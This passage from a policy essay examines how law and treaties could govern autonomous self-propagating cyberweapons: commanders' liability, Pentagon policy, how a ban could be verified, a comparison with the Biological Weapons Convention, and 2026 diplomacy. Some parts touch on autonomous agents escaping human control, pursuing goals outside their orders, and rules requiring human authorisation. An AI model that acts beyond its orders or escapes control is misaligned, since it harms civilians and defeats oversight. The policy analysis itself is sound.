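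Buchan and Tsagourias propose using command responsibility instead. Under this doctrine, a commander is liable for failing to prevent or repress crimes by subordinates whom he effectively controlled, if he knew or should have known about the crimes. Courts developed the doctrine for human soldiers, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyberweapon resembles a soldier because it also makes decisions within a system of command. They think the weapon only has to do something the law forbids, such as directly attacking a civilian network, and does not need a guilty mind.

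Under existing law, a commander would be expected to test the weapon, understand its limits, and pay attention to reports of defects. If it malfunctions, he must reprogram it or switch it off. If it is in a closed network where he cannot reach it, he may have to warn the enemy about it. That would reveal the weapon, but it may be the only way left to protect civilians.

An officer who takes command may inherit a worm already in place. International courts have held that a new commander is not responsible for failing to punish crimes committed under the previous one. Buchan and Tsagourias think the new commander should at least have to repair or withdraw the weapon. If he learns that a delayed payload will cause a crime during his command, they say he must try to stop it.

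The weak point of their proposal is its requirement of effective control. They accept that control over a weapon in a closed network is open to question and that a court would have to examine the facts of each case. If a weapon pursues a goal outside its orders, they say the commander is not responsible under this doctrine. A commander could therefore reduce his liability by releasing a weapon he cannot control.

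Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon if he has no control over it, cannot reliably predict its actions or has not tested it. This standard helps to show that a commander who deployed such a weapon should have known about the danger, but a prosecutor would still have to prove effective control. A court could find that the commander had control when he decided to release the weapon. It would also have to accept software as a subordinate, which goes well beyond the existing cases.

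### The Pentagon's exclusion of cyberweapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover cyber operations. The original 2012 version excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The January 2023 version kept the exclusion but referred to cyberspace "capabilities" instead.

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that these weapons have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Neither requirement applies to a military worm under this directive, but the law of war and the duty of legal review still do.

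Scharre thinks that including cyberweapons would probably have prevented the original policy from being adopted. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, cite his account and attribute the omission to a lack of time and the risk of further complicating the subject. These were reasons to leave cyberweapons out of the 2012 policy, but they do not show that such weapons need less human judgement or explain why the department left them out again in 2023.

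Even without the exclusion, the 2023 directive would not cover a worm that the CIA released. The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes.

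## Whether a ban could be agreed, checked and kept

Existing law does not ban all worms, so a government that wanted to outlaw them all would need a new agreement. Sceptics doubt that states would sign one, and expect that any state that did would cheat because nobody could catch it. These doubts apply to most arms treaties, but some are stronger for software.

### Anderson's question

In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, Kenneth Anderson (2016) asks why there is no "Ban Killer Apps" campaign, but he does not call for a ban on cyberweapons. He also opposes a ban on killer robots, because armies would lose technology that might spare civilians. His question challenges the reasoning of campaigners against killer robots. He argues that if danger justifies an urgent treaty, they should have started with cyberweapons.

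In 2016 cyberweapons were already proliferating, while Anderson considered truly autonomous robots to be still in the future. A small team can write a cyberweapon without the industrial base that an advanced military drone requires. Malware can also spread through networks that civilians depend on, whereas a robot stays on its battlefield and cannot reproduce. Anderson compares self-replicating malware to biological warfare.

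He argues that a ban on robots would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on cyberweapons. Robots use much the same technology as self-driving cars, and a state could sign a treaty and keep building robots in secret. He therefore rejects the explanation that campaigners ignore cyberweapons because a ban on them could not work.

Anderson's own hypotheses are mostly about self-interest. Many states can make cyberweapons and want to keep that option, but only a few can make advanced robots, so the others gain by restraining those few. States that already own cyberweapons have also had to think about what a treaty would say and how anyone would enforce it, while it is easier to agree on sweeping principles for a weapon that nobody has yet.

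Later events support only part of this. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries backed binding rules on autonomous weapons at talks in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. That fits his account of self-interest. But weapons with autonomous features have raised concern in Ukraine and Sudan, and support for a treaty has continued since they appeared.

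Many campaigners also object to a machine deciding to kill a person, regardless of how much harm the weapon does. Most malware kills nobody, so someone who accepts this argument can consistently oppose killer robots but not malware. Anderson rejects the argument because he thinks the law should judge weapons by their effects. But for someone who mainly fears uncontrollable harm, his comparison is a good reason for the campaign to oppose worms too, which is the opposite of what he wants.

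Anderson would rather have each state review its own weapons and let common standards develop slowly. He and Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School had already recommended this for autonomous weapons generally, in a paper that Waxman summarises in Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They argued that a global ban would not stop the states that would be most dangerous with such weapons. But Anderson concedes that standards can become common only if leading states share enough information, and he describes cyberweapons as national secrets. This secrecy would hinder his alternative as well as make a ban hard to check.

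### Objections to a ban, and the replies

A ban on possessing self-propagating weapons is almost impossible to check. Unlike a missile silo, a worm fits on a memory card, and a state that deletes one copy in front of inspectors can keep another. Inspection could also ruin the weapon, because the owner would have to show the inspectors its exploits, and a rival who learned of them could fix the flaws they rely on or use the exploits itself.

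A ban on releasing worms is more practical than a ban on developing them, because a worm leaves copies on its victims' machines. Analysts needed only weeks to work out much of how the Morris worm and Stuxnet functioned. A worm that spreads little, like the early version of Stuxnet, can go unnoticed, so a ban on release would mostly catch worms that spread widely, which are also the most likely to harm bystanders.

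Defenders need many of the same tools as attackers. Companies hire people to break into their networks, and the Toronto researchers built a working worm to study what it could do. A treaty that outlawed the code would stop such work. A treaty could instead outlaw an act, such as releasing self-copying code onto computers without their owners' consent. The Toronto experiment would then be legal, and so would automatic defences on a company's own network. Welchia's well-meaning author would have broken the rule, which seems right given the disruption the worm caused.

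Attackers are also hard to identify, especially if their worm has no command channel. Investigators still succeed sometimes. For example, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya less than eight months after its release. Russia denied it, and denial is easy when the accusers keep their best intelligence secret.

A ban can deter violations even if investigators often fail to identify the violator, but the penalty then has to be larger. If a state expects others to trace one in four of its violations to it, the penalty for a traced violation must be more than four times what the state gains from each violation. Charging Russian officers who will probably never enter an American courtroom is a much smaller penalty than that.

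Finally, a state may fear that keeping its promise will lose it a war. This fear is reasonable if Messinger is right that attackers will eventually have no practical alternative to autonomy. But a state that gives up only self-copying weapons can keep its remotely operated malware, its spies and its missiles, and can use any of them against an enemy that releases a worm. It mainly loses a way into air-gapped plants. If the ban holds, it also avoids the risk of a worm spreading back to the country that released it, as NotPetya did when it reached Rosneft.

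### Rules without inspections

A ban on self-propagation can change what a state does even without inspections. A military lawyer reviewing a weapon would only have to determine whether it copies itself, rather than predict where it will go or whom it will harm. A commander would find it harder to get a self-propagating weapon approved, and an officer who knew about a secret one would have a clear violation to report. Stigma could also deter states, since allies might refuse to share intelligence with a state that used a forbidden weapon.

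All of this works best in countries where lawyers can say no to commanders. Anderson worries that a ban would therefore restrain scrupulous states and leave the others free.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may still keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, for example. A treaty on computer worms could allow defensive research in the same way, by making purpose part of the test. The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

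The Soviet Union helped to create the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid weapons research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

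A ban on possessing worms would be hard to check. The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme officially secret for years, so a government could surely hide the five to ten core developers that Symantec thought Stuxnet had needed. But the release of a worm is easier to prove than the release of a pathogen, because anyone with a sample can study the code. Independent foreign scientists could not investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk until 1992.

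The convention had some effect on the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could not openly threaten anyone with weapons they denied having, and exposure embarrassed their successors. Most other members seem to have kept their promise, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaty. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers doubted their military value. States do see value in cyberweapons, so a similar treaty would require them to give up more.

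### Three forms of rule

A treaty could forbid a property of the weapon, forbid certain targets, or require a procedure before an attack. The main difference between these rules is who could notice a violation.

| Rule | What a violation would look like | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No self-propagating weapons | Code on a victim's machine that copies itself to others without anyone starting each copy | Any security company that obtains a sample |
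| No attacks on hospitals, power or nuclear command | Malware that shuts down a hospital's computers or a power station | The operator and its investigators; for nuclear command, perhaps only the victim's government |
| Human authorisation | An agent that destroys something no official had approved | The attacker's own auditors, legislators and whistleblowers |

A ban on self-propagation would be the easiest to check, because outsiders would not need to know what the attacker intended. It would have outlawed NotPetya, but also Stuxnet, which did far less harm to bystanders. It would allow TRISIS, which attackers placed by hand in a chemical plant's safety system. Some malware would be hard to classify as self-propagating or not. The early version of Stuxnet, for example, spread only through project files, so it may have needed an engineer to open an infected file on each new machine. A state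 could also avoid the ban by launching thousands of separate intrusions from its own servers.

A ban on attacking certain targets would protect what people most want to protect, whether or not the weapon copies itself. A grid operator will usually notice a power cut but may not know whether someone caused it deliberately. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals without singling them out, so a rule against deliberate attacks on hospitals might not cover it. Detecting a violation before it does damage is even harder, because malware in a power grid's control system may be there to spy or to sabotage, and its owner may not have decided which.

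A break-in at a nuclear command system might stay secret, because the victim would not want to reveal its weakness. A promise to stay out of such systems could still last without inspections, because both sides fear that an intrusion might be mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack.

Human authorisation is almost impossible to check from outside, since the malware looks the same whether or not a minister approved it. One exception is an attack that runs on somebody else's AI model. Anthropic could see when people stepped in during the 2025 spying campaign because the hackers were using its product. A state that ran its own model would leave no such record, so other governments would depend on their spies. Just Security recommends that the United States make HACCAs a priority for intelligence gathering. Even a complete record might show only that an official clicked "approve" without understanding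 the plan. A rule requiring human authorisation is therefore more useful for controlling a government's own forces than for checking on a rival.

In February 2017, three months before WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would have barred attacks on critical infrastructure and technology companies. It would also have required states to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them, and to keep any cyberweapons "limited, precise, and not reusable". A worm that checks its targets well might be precise, but it could hardly be made impossible to reuse, because every victim keeps a copy. Smith also wanted an independent body to investigate attacks and publish evidence about which state was responsible. That would make denials less convincing, although governments would still hold much of the best evidence. Governments have never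 opened negotiations on his proposal.

### Where governments stand

Governments have made the most progress on rules about targets. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law, and they should try to prevent the spread of malicious software tools. In July 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary groups. It takes decisions by consensus, and none of the eleven norms it inherited restricts autonomy or self-propagation.

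The UN talks on killer robots take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty covering weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. A conference of its members ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. But the CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single objection can block agreement, as Khaama Press explains.

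Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as systems that, once activated, attack on the basis of sensor data and predefined target characteristics. Stuxnet similarly compared each controller with a stored description. The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, a category that could include worms. But the talks are about lethal weapons, and their reported outcome includes no commitment on malware. States that want the new instrument to cover cyberweapons will probably have to say so explicitly in its text.

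American policy is moving away from a ban. The cyber strategy of March 2026 commits the government to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI", in a sentence that sets no limit on agents that spread. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets no such limit either, because it excludes cyberweapons. Earlier attempts at cyber arms control also found little support, according to Just Security.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' announcements don't mention cyberweapons. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary,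 Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also cover testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

After the meeting, Bessent announced what sounds like a rule requiring human authorisation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who orders a worm's release is involved in launching it, so the rule would permit a worm that made every later decision alone. Planting malware in peacetime might not count as a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding.

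Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A pledge not to hack nuclear command systems would fit well in that dialogue, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no commitment on cyberweapons and no date for the talks.

The channel for AI incidents may be more useful if a weapon escapes. A government that lost control of an agent could use it to warn the other side and explain how to stop the agent. The government would have to admit that the agent was its own, and probably reveal how it worked.
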